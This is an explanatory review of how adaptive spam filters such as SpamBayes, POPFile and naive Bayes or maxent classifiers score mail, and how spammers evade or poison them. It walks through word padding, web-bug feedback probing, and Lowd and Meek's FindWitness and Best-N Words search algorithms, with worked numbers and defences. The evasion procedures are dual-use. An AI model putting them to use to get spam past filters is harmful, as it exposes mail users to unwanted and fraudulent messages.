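# Probing, Evading and Desensitizing Adaptive Spam Filters

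## How an adaptive spam filter learns

A spam filter sorts incoming email into spam, which the recipient never asked for, and ham, which is legitimate email. Some filters follow rules that people write, but an adaptive filter learns its own rules from examples. It starts with old messages labeled spam or ham, counts what each group contains, and scores new mail by how closely it resembles each group. Retraining the filter on new mail, continually or perhaps once a week, keeps it up to date with what spammers send.

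Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* dates the first use of naive Bayes, the usual statistical method, against spam to 1998. The idea spread after the programmer Paul Graham published the online article *A Plan for Spam* in August 2002. That month, volunteers from the Python programming community started SpamBayes, a free filter that later became a common target for academic attacks.

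A filter that learns from its mail gives spammers more ways to attack it than a fixed filter does. They can probe it by sending test messages and watching which ones arrive. They can also desensitize it by sending mail that weakens its reaction to spam before the real campaign begins. Both attacks exploit the arithmetic the filter uses to classify new mail based on old mail, and most of that arithmetic can be done by hand.

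### Counts, weights and a threshold

The filter first splits each message into tokens, which are mostly words but also include things such as header fragments. Lowd and Meek trained their filters on 500,000 messages and kept every feature that occurred at least 10 times, which left just under 290,000 features. Rspamd, a current open-source filter, counts combinations of words within a window of five, which produces roughly five times as many tokens as words.

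Splitting a message into tokens is usually the only part of a learning filter that does not learn. Zdziarski (2008) complained in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?* that programmers fix the parsing rules in advance, so every copy of the software reads mail in the same way and a spammer can find out by trial and error what it misreads. He thought that nearly every recent attack exploited a weakness in this parsing. A familiar example is writing "vi@gra" for "Viagra", which a person reads as the same word but the filter counts as a different token.

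Next come the counts. For each token the filter records how many spam messages and how many ham messages contained it. Naive Bayes turns these counts into odds by assuming that, within each class, tokens occur independently of one another. (They don't. "Refinance" and "mortgage" travel together, hence "naive".) Under that assumption the probabilities multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

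$$\ln\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid X)}{P(\text{ham}\mid X)}=\ln\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{ham})}+\sum_i \ln\frac{P(x_i\mid \text{spam})}{P(x_i\mid \text{ham})}$$

The first term on the right reflects how common spam is overall. Each later term is the weight of one token, which is positive if the token is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in ham. The filter adds up the weights and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. Lowd and Meek point out that the trained filter consists of only a list of weights and this threshold.

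Take a filter that has trained on 1,000 spam and 1,000 ham messages and treats the two classes as equally likely beforehand, so that the first term is zero. Its threshold is 2. "Refinance" occurs in 100 of the spam messages and 2 of the ham, which gives it a weight of ln(0.100/0.002) = ln 50 = 3.91. "Meeting" occurs in 5 spam and 80 ham, for a weight of ln(0.005/0.080) = −2.77. A message whose only telling token is "refinance" scores 3.91, and the filter blocks it. Add the word "meeting" and the score drops to 1.14, so the message goes through. The offer in it is the same as before. (Strictly, the formula also has a small term for each known token that is absent. Leaving out "meeting" would add 0.08 to the first score, which changes nothing here.)

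A score of 1.14 means odds of about 3 to 1 that the message is spam. The filter still delivers it because a threshold of 2 requires odds of more than 7 to 1. The threshold is deliberately high because marking a legitimate message as spam does more harm than delivering a spam message.

A false positive is ham that the filter blocks as spam, and a false negative is spam that it delivers as ham. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives. Most people would much rather delete a stray advertisement than lose a letter because, as Robinson explains in *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem*, one spam in the inbox does no great harm, but one good email lost in the spam folder might. In *A TREC along the Spam Track with SpamBayes*, Meyer describes preparing SpamBayes for a 2005 contest between filters. He thought a cut-off of about 0.4 on its scale from 0 to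 1 would probably give the best results, but he set it at 0.6, accepting more false negatives to avoid false positives.

The spammer wants false negatives, so the usual setting already leans the spammer's way. (There are attackers who want false positives, for instance to keep a rival's bid from arriving, but they are after something else.)

### How SpamBayes scores a message

The plain formula breaks down on rare tokens. Had "refinance" occurred in no ham at all, its weight would have been infinite and no quantity of innocent words could have offset it. Tim Peters, the lead author of the early SpamBayes code, describes the same trouble on that filter's scale in *Give up on experimental_ham_spam_imbalance_adjustment?* (2003): a single token with a score of exactly 0 or 1 forces the whole message to 0 or 1, whatever else it contains. SpamBayes therefore computes each token's score in two steps.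 The raw score compares the share of spam that contains token *w* with the share of ham that does:

$$p(w)=\frac{N_S(w)/N_S}{N_S(w)/N_S+N_H(w)/N_H}$$

Here N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and ham messages in training, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of those that contain the token. The second step pulls the raw score towards a neutral guess *x*:

$$f(w)=\frac{s\,x+N(w)\,p(w)}{s+N(w)}$$

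N(w) is the number of training messages of either kind that contain the token, and *s* sets how much weight the guess gets. Peters gives the values in use as x = 0.5 and s = 0.45. With these values, a word seen only once, in a spam message, scores 0.84 instead of 1. The correction barely changes the scores of tokens with plenty of data, moving "refinance" from 0.980 to 0.978 and "meeting" from 0.059 to 0.061.

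According to Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, SpamBayes uses at most 150 tokens per message, those with scores furthest from 0.5, and ignores any that score between 0.4 and 0.6. Ignoring this middle range is partly a security measure. Unknown words score 0.5, so made-up words don't affect the result. Peters, in *Back to language issue (long)* (2003), warned that using tokens in this range would create a weakness spammers could exploit.

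Robinson combined the remaining token scores with a method that the statistician R. A. Fisher devised for pooling the results of separate significance tests. The filter multiplies the *n* scores together, takes the logarithm of the product and multiplies it by −2. If the scores were independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, the result would follow a chi-square distribution with 2*n* degrees of freedom, so the filter can look up the probability, H, that chance alone would produce a value at least as large. H is close to 0 when a message contains many hammy words.

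H is a poor detector of spam, though. A product reacts strongly to factors near 0 (changing 0.01 to 0.001 divides it by ten) and barely at all to factors near 1. So the filter runs the calculation again with 1 − f(w) in place of f(w), and gets a second number, S, which falls close to 0 when a message is full of spammy words. The final score is

$$I=\frac{1+H-S}{2}$$

The score lies near 1 for spam and near 0 for ham. Emails aren't random collections of independent words, and Robinson calls the assumption that they are a "straw dog", meant to be rejected in the direction of either spam or ham. He therefore treats H and S as indicators rather than true probabilities. He reports that in tests on large numbers of hand-sorted emails, the method agreed with human judgment more consistently than naive Bayes did, but he doesn't claim to know why.

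When a message contains strong evidence of both ham and spam, H and S are both tiny and the score I is near 0.5. Robinson's example is a friend forwarding a spam during a conversation about spam. SpamBayes labels such mail "unsure", a third label alongside ham and spam. Meyer gives the default boundaries as 0.20 and 0.90, which are asymmetric, again to avoid false positives. Nelson and colleagues give the lower boundary as 0.15. According to Meyer, SpamBayes typically labels between 1 and 5% of mail unsure.

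On the counts from the earlier example, "refinance" alone scores 0.98, and SpamBayes labels the message spam. Adding "meeting" lowers the score to 0.56, which is unsure. It takes five tokens as hammy as "meeting" to lower it to 0.12, which is ham under either account of the default thresholds. SpamBayes is harder to fool than the plain sum, but adding hammy tokens still works. An unsure label may also be enough for the spammer. Nelson and colleagues note that some mail programs leave unsure messages in the inbox, while others move them to a separate folder, which people do look through now and then.

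These methods are still in use. The documentation of SpamAssassin, another widely used open-source filter, describes its learning component in terms of Graham's article and Robinson's chi-square method, and Rspamd also uses the chi-square calculation. Both filters add the result to those of many other rules, so a message that gets past the word statistics can still be blocked.

### Where the labels come from

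All these counts depend on someone labelling which messages are spam, and in a personal filter that is the user. The project's FAQ, SpamBayes (2009), advises starting with 10 to 20 messages of each kind, then training only on mistakes and on mail labelled unsure. Users of the Outlook version train the filter with two buttons, "Delete as Spam" and "Recover from Spam". The web version fills in its own guess beside each message, and the user corrects the occasional mistake. This is convenient, but any wrong guess the user misses becomes a training label. The FAQ warns that training spam as ham, or the reverse, can badly confuse the filter.

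The alternative is to train on everything. Nelson and colleagues assume an organisation that retrains SpamBayes, perhaps weekly, on all the mail its users receive, so any message an attacker sends ends up in the training set. Meyer writes that earlier tests had always favoured training only on messages the filter got wrong or was unsure about, but in his own 2005 runs the version trained on everything did slightly better on the contest's main ranking measure (0.172 against 0.209, where lower is better). The two versions also split up messages differently, so the comparison is weak evidence about which training method is better.

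Training on everything still requires a label for each message, and few people will sort all their mail by hand, so some filters label messages automatically. By default, SpamAssassin learns a message as ham if its rules give it less than 0.1 points and as spam if they give it more than 12. It excludes the Bayesian component's points from this score so that the component isn't trained on its own verdicts. Rspamd's automatic learning, which administrators can switch on, runs after all the rules, including the statistical ones. By default, it also stops learning from a class whose count of learned messages exceeds the other's by more than about 11%. These precautions limit the damage from a bad label, but spam that scores low enough on the other rules is still added to the ham counts.

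Large mail services pool the labels of many users. Lowd and Meek's 500,000 messages came from Hotmail users who volunteered to sort some of their own mail. Because each volunteer labelled so few messages, Lowd and Meek trained one filter on all of them. They let their filters block 10% of the mail labelled legitimate, partly because the labels were rough. Users mislabel messages by accident or out of malice, or disagree about what spam is.

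Gmail works on the same principle at a far larger scale. Google (2007) told its users that when many people report an email, the system starts blocking similar ones "pretty quickly", and that each user's own reports also train a personal filter, which can override the shared one. Kumaran (2022), in *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*, adds that Gmail also learns when users show that they want a sender's mail. By the end of 2024 Gmail had more than 2.5 billion users, and Wen (2024), in *Email scams surge over the holiday*, describes a language model that reviews the spam they report. Because Gmail pools reports, one careless user has very little effect on the shared filter, but anyone who controls many accounts can influence it more.

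### Two ways in

A spammer can't edit the filter's weights but does choose the words they apply to. The spammer's first option is therefore to leave the filter as it is and change the message, by finding out or guessing which tokens carry negative weight and adding enough of them. In the refinancing offer, "meeting" was such a token. Researchers call this strategy an exploratory attack.

The other option, a causative attack, is to change what the filter learns, which can take surprisingly little mail. Peters gives the example of a filter trained on 30,000 ham messages and 100 spam, where the word "fudge" has appeared in 100 of the ham messages and none of the spam. The word's score is 0.002, very strong evidence of ham. If one training spam contains the word, the score jumps to 0.75. This filter's training data is badly unbalanced, though Peters had heard from users whose filters were worse.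 The jump is also in the wrong direction for a spammer, who needs words typical of spam to score as ham.

The balanced filter in the earlier example is only slightly sturdier. If it learns 12 more messages containing "refinance" as ham, the word's weight falls from 3.91 to 1.98, and the original message passes with no added words. The difficulty for the spammer is getting those 12 messages into the training set as ham. But Nelson and colleagues assumed in their experiments that an attacker's mail always enters as spam.

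## The first word-adding attacks, 2003 to 2006

Spammers began by padding their messages with innocent words, without trying to influence the filter's training. At first this didn't worry the people who wrote Bayesian filters, as filters that score tokens in this way are usually called. Zdziarski recalled in 2008 that most of them had expected such filters to end the cat-and-mouse game with spammers. In December 2002 Graham argued that to outweigh a word like "refinance", a spammer needs words that are unusually common in the recipient's own ham, such as friends' names or terms from work. These differ from person to person, and Graham thought spammers had no way to find them out.

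### What spammers added

*The Spammer's Compendium* (Graham-Cumming, 2003) was already cataloguing spammers' tricks by January 2003. John Graham-Cumming, who compiled it, also wrote the free Bayesian filter POPFile. Some spammers wrote random words in white text on a white background. One pasted a news report about Iraq inside a bogus HTML tag, which mail programs don't display. Another sent an email with a mortgage advertisement in the HTML part, which the recipient would see, and a passage about farm tenancies in the plain-text part.

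The padding became common within a year. Anthony Baxter, a SpamBayes developer, said in *Random Acts of Spamness* (Delio, 2004) that at least half the spam he looked at by then contained a paragraph or two of random words. Until recently he had seen one or two such messages a week. *Novelty, Trends and Questions* (Graham-Cumming, 2004) analysed 28 million spam messages that the security company Sophos had trapped between July 2003 and April 2004. It found that 80% of them used some kind of trick, and that hidden "good" words were still a popular one.

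Most of these attacks achieved little. In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) reported that his filter still caught over 99.7% of spam. Most random dictionary words had never appeared in his mail, so the filter gave them neutral scores. Passages from books or news articles didn't much resemble his mail either. Adding words could even make spam easier to catch. In *Random Word Spam*, Skoll (2004) noticed that the added words were so odd that his filter treated them as strong signs of spam when they appeared again.

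Some padded spam did get through. In *spam with anti-bayesian parts*, vogt (2004) reported receiving messages with two lines of advertising and twenty lines of random words. The filter gave them a 70% probability of being spam but delivered them because its threshold was higher. *Weird Spam* (Meyer, 2004) describes a message that scored 1% on one person's copy of SpamBayes and 99% on Meyer's. The two copies had learned from different people's mail, and Graham was counting on such differences between users' filters.

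### Guessing the words, or finding them out

Graham-Cumming tested Graham's argument on POPFile and presented the results at a spam conference at MIT in January 2004. He distinguished passive attacks, in which the spammer adds words but gets no feedback, from active attacks, in which the spammer learns which messages arrived. Graham-Cumming (2006) summarises both tests in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*.

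For the passive test, he added random words to a short spam that POPFile had caught. Only 0.04% of the modified messages got through.

The active test used the same kind of padding but added a web bug, a remote image that the mail program fetches when someone opens the message. If each message has its own image address, the sender can see from the request which one the recipient opened. Graham-Cumming used these reports to train a second Bayesian filter on the words in the test messages. As Peters (2004) explains in *spam classification breaker*, the spammer reuses words from messages that got through and avoids words from messages that didn't. After 10,000 messages to a single user, Graham-Cumming had a small set of words that could get a spam past that user's filter.

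The words included "Berkshire" and "Marriott", which puzzled a reader of the news coverage. Peters guessed that Graham-Cumming had attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at a Marriott. Graham was therefore right that the best words are personal, but wrong that a spammer can't discover them.

At 10,000 test messages per person, though, discovering them this way for a list of a million addresses would take 10 billion messages before the first real advertisement went out. Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, dismissed the method as highly impractical for this reason. When many people share one filter, the spammer has to probe it only once, and Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, thought the attack might be useful in that case.

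There were also easier ways to find personal words. Graham-Cumming (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, found that around 40% of the uncommon words on web pages carrying his email address were pure ham in his filter. They worked less well than words found through feedback, but a program that already collects addresses from the web could collect the words too. Peters had seen a few spammers do something similar by sending their advertisement as a reply to a message the victim had posted on a public mailing list, with the original text included. He thought it would pass most filters but annoy the reader too much to sell anything.

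The remedy for the active attack is to stop the reports that the spammer uses to tell delivered messages from blocked ones. A mail program can do this by not fetching remote images. In *POPFile vs. POPFile*, Atwood welcomed a Windows XP update that made Outlook Express block images from senders outside the user's address book. Graham-Cumming's 2004 talk noted that frames and background sounds could also carry these reports, including a silent sound file that the mail program would fetch when someone opened the message. He advised filter vendors to disable web bugs in quarantined spam as well, since people sometimes open it.

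That last precaution also protects against a weakness in the spammer's data. Wittel and Wu point out that a web bug shows only that something fetched the file. A user who opens a message in the spam folder produces the same signal as one who opens it in the inbox. Spammers had the parts for an active attack by November 2003, when a SpamBayes user received a message containing both almost-white text and a web bug. Malayter (2003), in *spam designed to defeat Bayesian filters*, explained the bug as a way to confirm that the address was valid and that someone had viewed the message, which is a much simpler use than learning a filter's vocabulary.

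### Common words against SpamBayes and CRM114

Later in 2004, Wittel and Wu tried to improve the passive attack. Random dictionary words fail because few of them are in the filter's ham counts. Common English words should work better because they appear in nearly everyone's mail, and the spammer can choose them without feedback.

They drew 3,000 spam messages from SpamArchive and 3,000 ham messages from SpamAssassin's public collection. They trained SpamBayes on all 6,000, and trained a second filter, CRM114, only on the messages it got wrong, as its documentation recommended. They disguised a tiny advertisement for anti-spyware software, which had a sender, a subject, one sentence and a link. They added between 10 and 400 words to it, making 1,000 versions at each length, first with words from a dictionary and then with words from a list of common English. The table shows how many versions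 SpamBayes put in each category.

| Words added | Dictionary: spam | Dictionary: unsure | Dictionary: ham | Common: spam | Common: unsure | Common: ham |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 999 | 1 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 484 | 516 | 0 | 16 | 984 | 0 |
| 100 | 22 | 978 | 0 | 0 | 57 | 943 |
| 200 | 0 | 731 | 269 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 400 | 0 | 142 | 858 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

Adding 100 common words to a spam worked slightly better than adding 400 dictionary words. Graham-Cumming later wrote that 50 common words were enough to get a spam past SpamBayes, but that is true only if a rating of "unsure" counts as getting past the filter. Training the filter on the original advertisement barely helped, since 735 versions with 100 common words added were still classified as ham.

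CRM114 blocked every message with either list. Adding common words raised its median spam score, and adding more raised it further. The filters probably responded differently because CRM114 looks at patterns of several words, whereas SpamBayes scores each word separately. SpamBayes treats "meeting" as evidence of ham wherever it occurs, so a hundred mildly hammy words can outweigh the few spammy ones in a very short advertisement. In a random list, "meeting" appears without the words that usually surround it, so a filter that counts phrases has little reason to treat it as ham. Wittel and Wu suspected that some of the random sequences matched patterns CRM114 had learned from spam. They didn't test either explanation, and they also trained the two filters differently, so the comparison can't establish why the results differed.

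The SpamBayes developers found the result odd because common words should score near 0.5, in the middle range that SpamBayes ignores. Pitt (2004), in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, a thread on the developers' mailing list, suspected that the training mail was the cause. He thought 3,000 public ham messages would contain many more common words than one person's mail does. In the same thread, Meyer (2004) objected that the test message had almost no headers, that the ham and spam came from different collections, and that Wittel and Wu had removed spammy words from their list of common ones. One of them told a SpamAssassin developer, whose conference notes are in Apache (2004), that they left out the headers because the ham and spam had passed through different sets of mail servers, so the headers would have revealed which messages were spam.

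Meyer then repeated the experiment with SpamBayes trained on public mail and got much the same failure, with 781 of 1,000 versions labelled ham at 100 common words. When he trained the filter on his own mail, it labelled none of them ham at any length up to 400 words, although many became unsure. Meyer had also blamed training on every message, but his results don't support this. Two more selective training methods did worse than training on everything when he used public mail (985 and 998 versions labelled ham at 100 words), and neither labelled any version ham when he used his own. The results depended on whose mail the filter had learned from. The evidence, which comes from one person's mail, suggests that common words are a poor attack on a well-trained personal filter and probably a better one on a filter trained on a mixture of people's mail.

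### One word, a thousand times

POPFile had its own weakness. It counted every occurrence of a word, on the theory that a word that appears ten times matters more than one that appears once, whereas SpamBayes counts each word only once per message. POPFile also used every token it knew, including those with nearly neutral scores, except for a list of very common words.

In *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006) took a real pharmacy advertisement that POPFile had scored as spam with probability 0.999829. They picked a word at random from the thousand most common English words, got "one", and added it to the message a thousand times. POPFile then classified the message as ham.

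"One" was hardly a ham word at all. POPFile gave it a probability of 0.5356 for ham and 0.4644 for spam. In the logarithms of the earlier section, the original message and each copy of the word contribute

$$\ln\frac{0.999829}{0.000171}=8.67 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \ln\frac{0.4644}{0.5356}=-0.143$$

Dividing 8.67 by 0.143 gives a little under 61, so 61 copies would have tipped this message towards ham. A thousand copies bring the total to about −134, which matches the spam probability POPFile reported, roughly 6 × 10⁻⁵⁹. The attack exploits the "naive" assumption in naive Bayes that words are independent. Repeating "one" adds no new information about the message, but POPFile added the weight of every copy.

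The spammer also doesn't need to know much about the recipient. Guillion and Graham-Cumming examined the databases of several long-time POPFile users and found that 50% to 80% of the most common words leaned towards ham. They inferred that a spammer who picked one of these common words at random would get through 50% to 80% of the time, whereas POPFile users normally reported that less than 1% of spam reached them. The 50% to 80% success rate is an estimate from word counts, since they demonstrated the attack on individual messages, not on a large sample.

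POPFile had simple fixes available. It could ignore more common words, limit how often it counted a word within one message, or skip words with scores near 0.5. This particular trick would not have worked against SpamBayes, which already had such safeguards.

### Two meanings of "Bayesian poisoning"

A POPFile user who found the pharmacy advertisement in the inbox would normally reclassify it as spam. The correction adds 1,000 to the spam count for "one", which makes the word less useful for evading the filter but also makes legitimate mail containing it look more like spam.

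People called both effects "Bayesian poisoning", and many arguments about whether it worked were about different effects. When Peters wrote in December 2003 that random words were of little use against Bayesian filters, Kindred (2003), in *Is this a sign of future problems ?*, asked whether spammers might instead be trying to make ham look like spam. Six months later Boing Boing (2004) reported a similar worry from the computer scientist Ed Felten that a spammer could get messages containing a chosen word blocked by putting that word in enough spam.

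Stern and colleagues described "Bayes poison" as an attempt to get one spam accepted, but then tested what happens when a filter trains on poisoned mail. They added 100 common words to the body of every spam message in both the training and test sets. The filter caught all the spam, up from 99.6%, but also blocked more ham. Wittel and Wu had used much the same padding and got the opposite result, because their SpamBayes filter had not trained on the padded messages. When a filter learns padded spam as spam, the padding becomes evidence of spam. SpamAssassin's *Bayes Evasion Theory* (2004), a conference slide, presents conversational English as "an attack that does work", but that attack also depends on users training on the spam, and it works by biasing the filter against ham.

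Commercial interests also made it harder to tell whether poisoning worked. In his 2006 review, Graham-Cumming noted that Postini and Cloudmark, which sold non-Bayesian filters, said it did, while Graham and the company Process Software, whose filters were Bayesian, said it didn't. Blosser and Josephsen (2004) had already written in *Scalable Centralized Bayesian Spam Mitigation with Bogofilter* that Bayesian filters were getting less attention because of vulnerabilities, some real and some imagined.

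Graham-Cumming distinguished attacks that deliver spam from attacks that cause false positives, and reviewed the published tests of each. Random words were ineffective, feedback was very effective, and carefully chosen words worked in some cases, as Lowd and Meek had shown the year before. He then tried an attack that fits neither category, because it corrupts the filter's later classifications to let spam in.

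The idea is to flood the filter with junk that it correctly recognises as spam. Thousands of spam messages without a given token shrink the share of spam that contains it, and its weight falls. Add 100,000 such messages to the earlier example and the weight of "refinance" drops from 3.91 to −0.70, which makes it a slightly hammy word. (This assumes that the filter goes on treating spam and ham as equally likely beforehand. If it learns that spam has become far more common, the first term of the formula rises and offsets part of the loss.)

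For the test, Graham-Cumming trained a naive Bayes filter on SpamAssassin's public mail and ran 10,075 of his own messages through it, 3,417 of them spam. The filter also trained itself on every message, using its own verdict as the label. He added junk messages to the real mail, each with the headers of a real spam and a body of one random eight-letter word. The filter caught 99.80% of spam without the junk and just under 97% with 100 junk messages for every real spam.

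The attack took 341,700 junk messages to get 101 spam messages delivered, about 3,400 for each. The borrowed headers may have limited the damage, since their tokens kept appearing in spam and so kept their weight. Graham-Cumming called the attack impractical and easy to defeat, either by purging rare words from the database or by not training on every message. He concluded that Bayesian poisoning is "real, but either impractical or defeatable". Still, the junk messages weakened the filter's reaction to spam without any wrong labels, so the attack could work even if all of the attacker's mail enters training as spam.

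## Good word lists and the defence of retraining, 2004 to 2008

The early experiments showed that some added words get spam delivered and most don't, but not how many words a typical spam needs or how easily a spammer can find them. Lowd and Meek measured both in 2005 and called the technique a good word attack. Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, found that earlier research had concentrated mainly on this attack.

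The study trained its filters on the Hotmail messages described earlier, all received before May 2004. It then tested them on 10,000 messages from the first eight days of May, which came from users who were not in the training data.

### Two filters built from the same parts

One filter was naive Bayes, and the other was a maximum entropy (maxent) filter, which statisticians know as logistic regression. Both add up token weights and compare the total with a threshold. Naive Bayes computes each weight from the counts of one token, while maxent adjusts all the weights together to make the scores fit the training labels as closely as possible. If "refinance" and "mortgage" nearly always appear together, naive Bayes counts the same evidence twice, but maxent can divide it between them. With both filters set to block 10% of legitimate mail, maxent let through 31% less spam.

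To compare weights across the two filters, Lowd and Meek rescaled them so that the median blocked spam scored 1 above the threshold. A word with a weight of −0.01 then provides 1% of the reduction needed to deliver that message, and a list of words whose weights sum to −1 gets half of all blocked spam through. The strongest good word in the naive Bayes filter had a weight of −0.13, so such a list needed at least eight words. The strongest in the maxent filter had a weight of −0.63, so two such words would in principle be enough.

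Lowd and Meek briefly tried a 5% setting instead of 10% and found both filters easier to attack, as expected, because a higher threshold leaves blocked spam a smaller margin to overcome. A filter in ordinary use probably has a higher threshold than the 10% setting gives, so spam would need fewer added words to get past it than the study reports.

### Choosing words without feedback

A spammer who gets no feedback from a filter has to guess which words will help a message get through. Lowd and Meek tried three ways of guessing. For each, they used the typical weight of the words it produced to estimate how many words a spammer would have to add to get the median blocked spam past the filter.

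Adding random dictionary words made spam easier for the filters to detect. The average dictionary word had a slightly positive weight in both filters, so adding 132 of them would have doubled the median spam's distance above the naive Bayes threshold. The filters had seen such words more often in spam than in ham, because by 2004 most email was spam and a lot of it already contained random words.

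The common-word attack uses the most frequent words in ordinary English. Lowd and Meek assumed that a spammer can't easily get other people's ham, so they used public word counts from 1987 Reuters news articles, from written and spoken British English, and from 1992 messages on Usenet, a network of discussion groups. The frequency-ratio attack also uses spam, which any spammer has in abundance. It ranks words by how much more frequent they are in ordinary English than in a public archive of spam from April 2004, and uses the highest-ranked ones. This is close to the calculation naive Bayes performs, with public text in place of the private ham.

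| Source of English | Common words: naive Bayes | Common words: maxent | Frequency ratio: naive Bayes | Frequency ratio: maxent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 1,350 | 1,420 | 112 | 735 |
| Written English | 1,920 | 2,110 | 133 | 305 |
| Spoken English | 1,470 | 1,040 | 159 | 256 |
| Usenet | 898 | 845 | 257 | 149 |

Common words were far less effective here than in Wittel and Wu's test against SpamBayes. Wittel and Wu's advertisement was one sentence long and contained little evidence of spam for the added words to outweigh, whereas the median Hotmail spam was an ordinary message. So a shared filter trained on many people's mail isn't necessarily easy to evade with common words.

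The frequency ratio is much better, but the source that worked best against naive Bayes worked worst against maxent, and vice versa. A spammer who gets no feedback can't tell which source suits the filter, so the best figures, 112 and 149 words, assume a lucky choice. Spoken English and Usenet were the safest sources, each needing fewer than 260 words against either filter.

### Finding the boundary, then testing words

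Lowd and Meek assumed that the spammer can send test messages and see how the filter labels them, and so does not have to guess which words help. Anyone with an account behind the filter can do this. Graham-Cumming's earlier feedback attack sent spam padded with random words, which revealed little whenever the filter blocked it. Lowd and Meek's method avoids this problem by starting from a message so close to the threshold that a single word can change its label.

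A routine called FindWitness produces that message. It starts with one message the filter accepts and one it blocks. It changes the accepted message one word at a time, first deleting the words that don't occur in the spam and then adding the words that do, and tests each version against the filter. It stops when the filter classifies a version as spam, and keeps the last two versions, which differ by one word and lie on opposite sides of the threshold.

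The filter in the earlier examples has a threshold of 2. The accepted message contains "meeting" (−2.77) and "Thursday" (−0.5). FindWitness deletes both and starts adding words from a loan advertisement. "Rates" brings the score to 1.2, "free" to 1.8, and "offer" to 2.3, and the filter blocks the message. The spammer can't see these scores and learns only that "rates free" arrives and "rates free offer" doesn't.

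First-N Words then adds each word of a dictionary, on its own, to the barely blocked message. If the message now arrives, the word is good. "Meeting" lowers the score from 2.3 to −0.47 and goes on the list, as would any word with a weight of −0.3 or lower. The search stops when the list has as many words as the spammer wants.

The method can fail if the last word FindWitness adds has a very large weight. If "refinance" (3.91) had come third instead of "offer", the barely blocked message would have scored 5.71. Adding "meeting" would have lowered the score only to 2.94, so the message would have stayed blocked and the spammer would have missed a strong good word. Lowd and Meek found this rare in practice, and the spammer can fix it by starting again from a different pair of messages.

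First-N Words accepts any word that is good enough, whereas Best-N Words looks for the strongest ones without seeing the filter's weights. It also collects spammy words, by adding dictionary words to the barely accepted message and keeping those that get it blocked, and tests good words against them. Suppose "mortgage" weighs 2.0 and raises the barely blocked message's score to 4.3. Adding "meeting" as well lowers the score to 1.53 and the message arrives, so "meeting" outweighs "mortgage". With "Thursday" instead, the score is 3.8 and the message stays blocked, so "Thursday" weighs less than "meeting".

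Each spammy word divides the remaining good words in this way into heavier and lighter ones. If adding the heavier words to those already chosen would still leave the list short, the algorithm adds them all and continues searching among the lighter ones. Otherwise it discards the lighter ones. It stops when the list is complete or when ten spammy words in a row have brought no progress. In the second case, it fills the remaining places at random from the words it has neither chosen nor discarded.

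Lowd and Meek ran each attack 100 times against each filter with a dictionary of 23,000 words. The table shows how many added words it took to get half of the blocked spam delivered, with the number of test messages in brackets.

| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maxent |
|---|---|---|
| Best frequency-ratio list | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First-N Words | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best-N Words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

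Whether the test messages are worth sending depends on the size of the campaign. Lowd and Meek thought it reasonable to send 100,000 of them to get 10 million emails past a filter, but thought 10,000 might be too many for a filter that guards only 1,000 accounts. Their figures suggest that First-N Words is the better choice for most spammers, since against maxent the more thorough search saves 11 words per message but needs about 65,000 more tests. A spammer could reduce the number of tests in either attack by testing many candidate words at once, or by testing only words with an extreme frequency ratio. Later work established guarantees on the number of tests such a search needs.

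### Why the more accurate filter was easier to beat

Maxent held up slightly better than naive Bayes when the spammer had to guess good words, but much worse when the spammer could test them on the filter. Even the quick search against maxent needed fewer words (20) than the thorough search against naive Bayes (29).

The average good word had about the same weight in both filters, −0.024 in naive Bayes and −0.023 in maxent, but maxent had many more words with very large positive or negative weights. A guessed list contains mostly words of middling weight, so a few very strong ones hardly affect it, but an attacker can find them by testing words against the filter. Double counting may also have protected naive Bayes a little, because a message full of related spam words scores far above the threshold and each good word then closes a smaller share of the gap.

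If large weights make a filter vulnerable, training can keep them small. Maxent training includes a penalty that pulls weights towards zero, and Lowd and Meek made it ten times stronger. Each attack then needed 60% to 100% more words and more test messages, though never more than three times as many messages. The filter was still easier to attack than naive Bayes. Lowd and Meek expected an even stronger penalty to make the filter harder to attack but less accurate on ordinary mail, so its designer would have to accept lower accuracy even if no attack came.

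### Hiding the answers or blurring them

Lowd and Meek doubted that filters could keep recognising the attack by its odd-looking block of unrelated words, because a spammer can search the web for paragraphs rich in good words or have a language model write sentences around them.

Blocking web bugs doesn't stop all feedback. Graham-Cumming pointed out that a spammer can also learn what happened to a message from non-delivery reports and the receiving mail server's error messages. Blocking all of this feedback can protect a personal filter on the recipient's computer. It doesn't help a large mail service much, since a spammer can open an account there, send it test messages and see which ones reach the inbox.

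Another idea is for the filter to deliberately give the wrong verdict now and then. A single wrong verdict would make both search algorithms fail as written, but Lowd and Meek argued that a spammer can repeat each test and average the results. If the filter gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time, sending the same message three times and taking the majority verdict brings the error below 3%. This defence triples the number of test messages the spammer has to send, but it also misclassifies one legitimate message in ten.

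A filter could confine the errors to messages near the threshold, where the search takes place. Lowd and Meek objected that a spammer could then infer from inconsistent answers that a message was near the threshold, which is what FindWitness is designed to find out.

They had no experiment to support their argument, but later theory largely supports it for spam. In *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, Vorobeychik and Li (2014) analysed a defender who switches at random between two different filters. They found that the defender should nearly always either choose between the two with equal probability or use only the better one, though they had expected the best mix to shift gradually towards the more accurate filter as its advantage grew. Equal probability is best when attacks are highly targeted, but the better filter alone is usually best when they are indiscriminate,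 as bulk spam mostly is. In their tests on email, switching also helped less as the two filters had more training data, because well-trained filters agree on most messages.

### Retraining on the attack

The only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective was frequent retraining, so that the filter learns the padding as a sign of spam.

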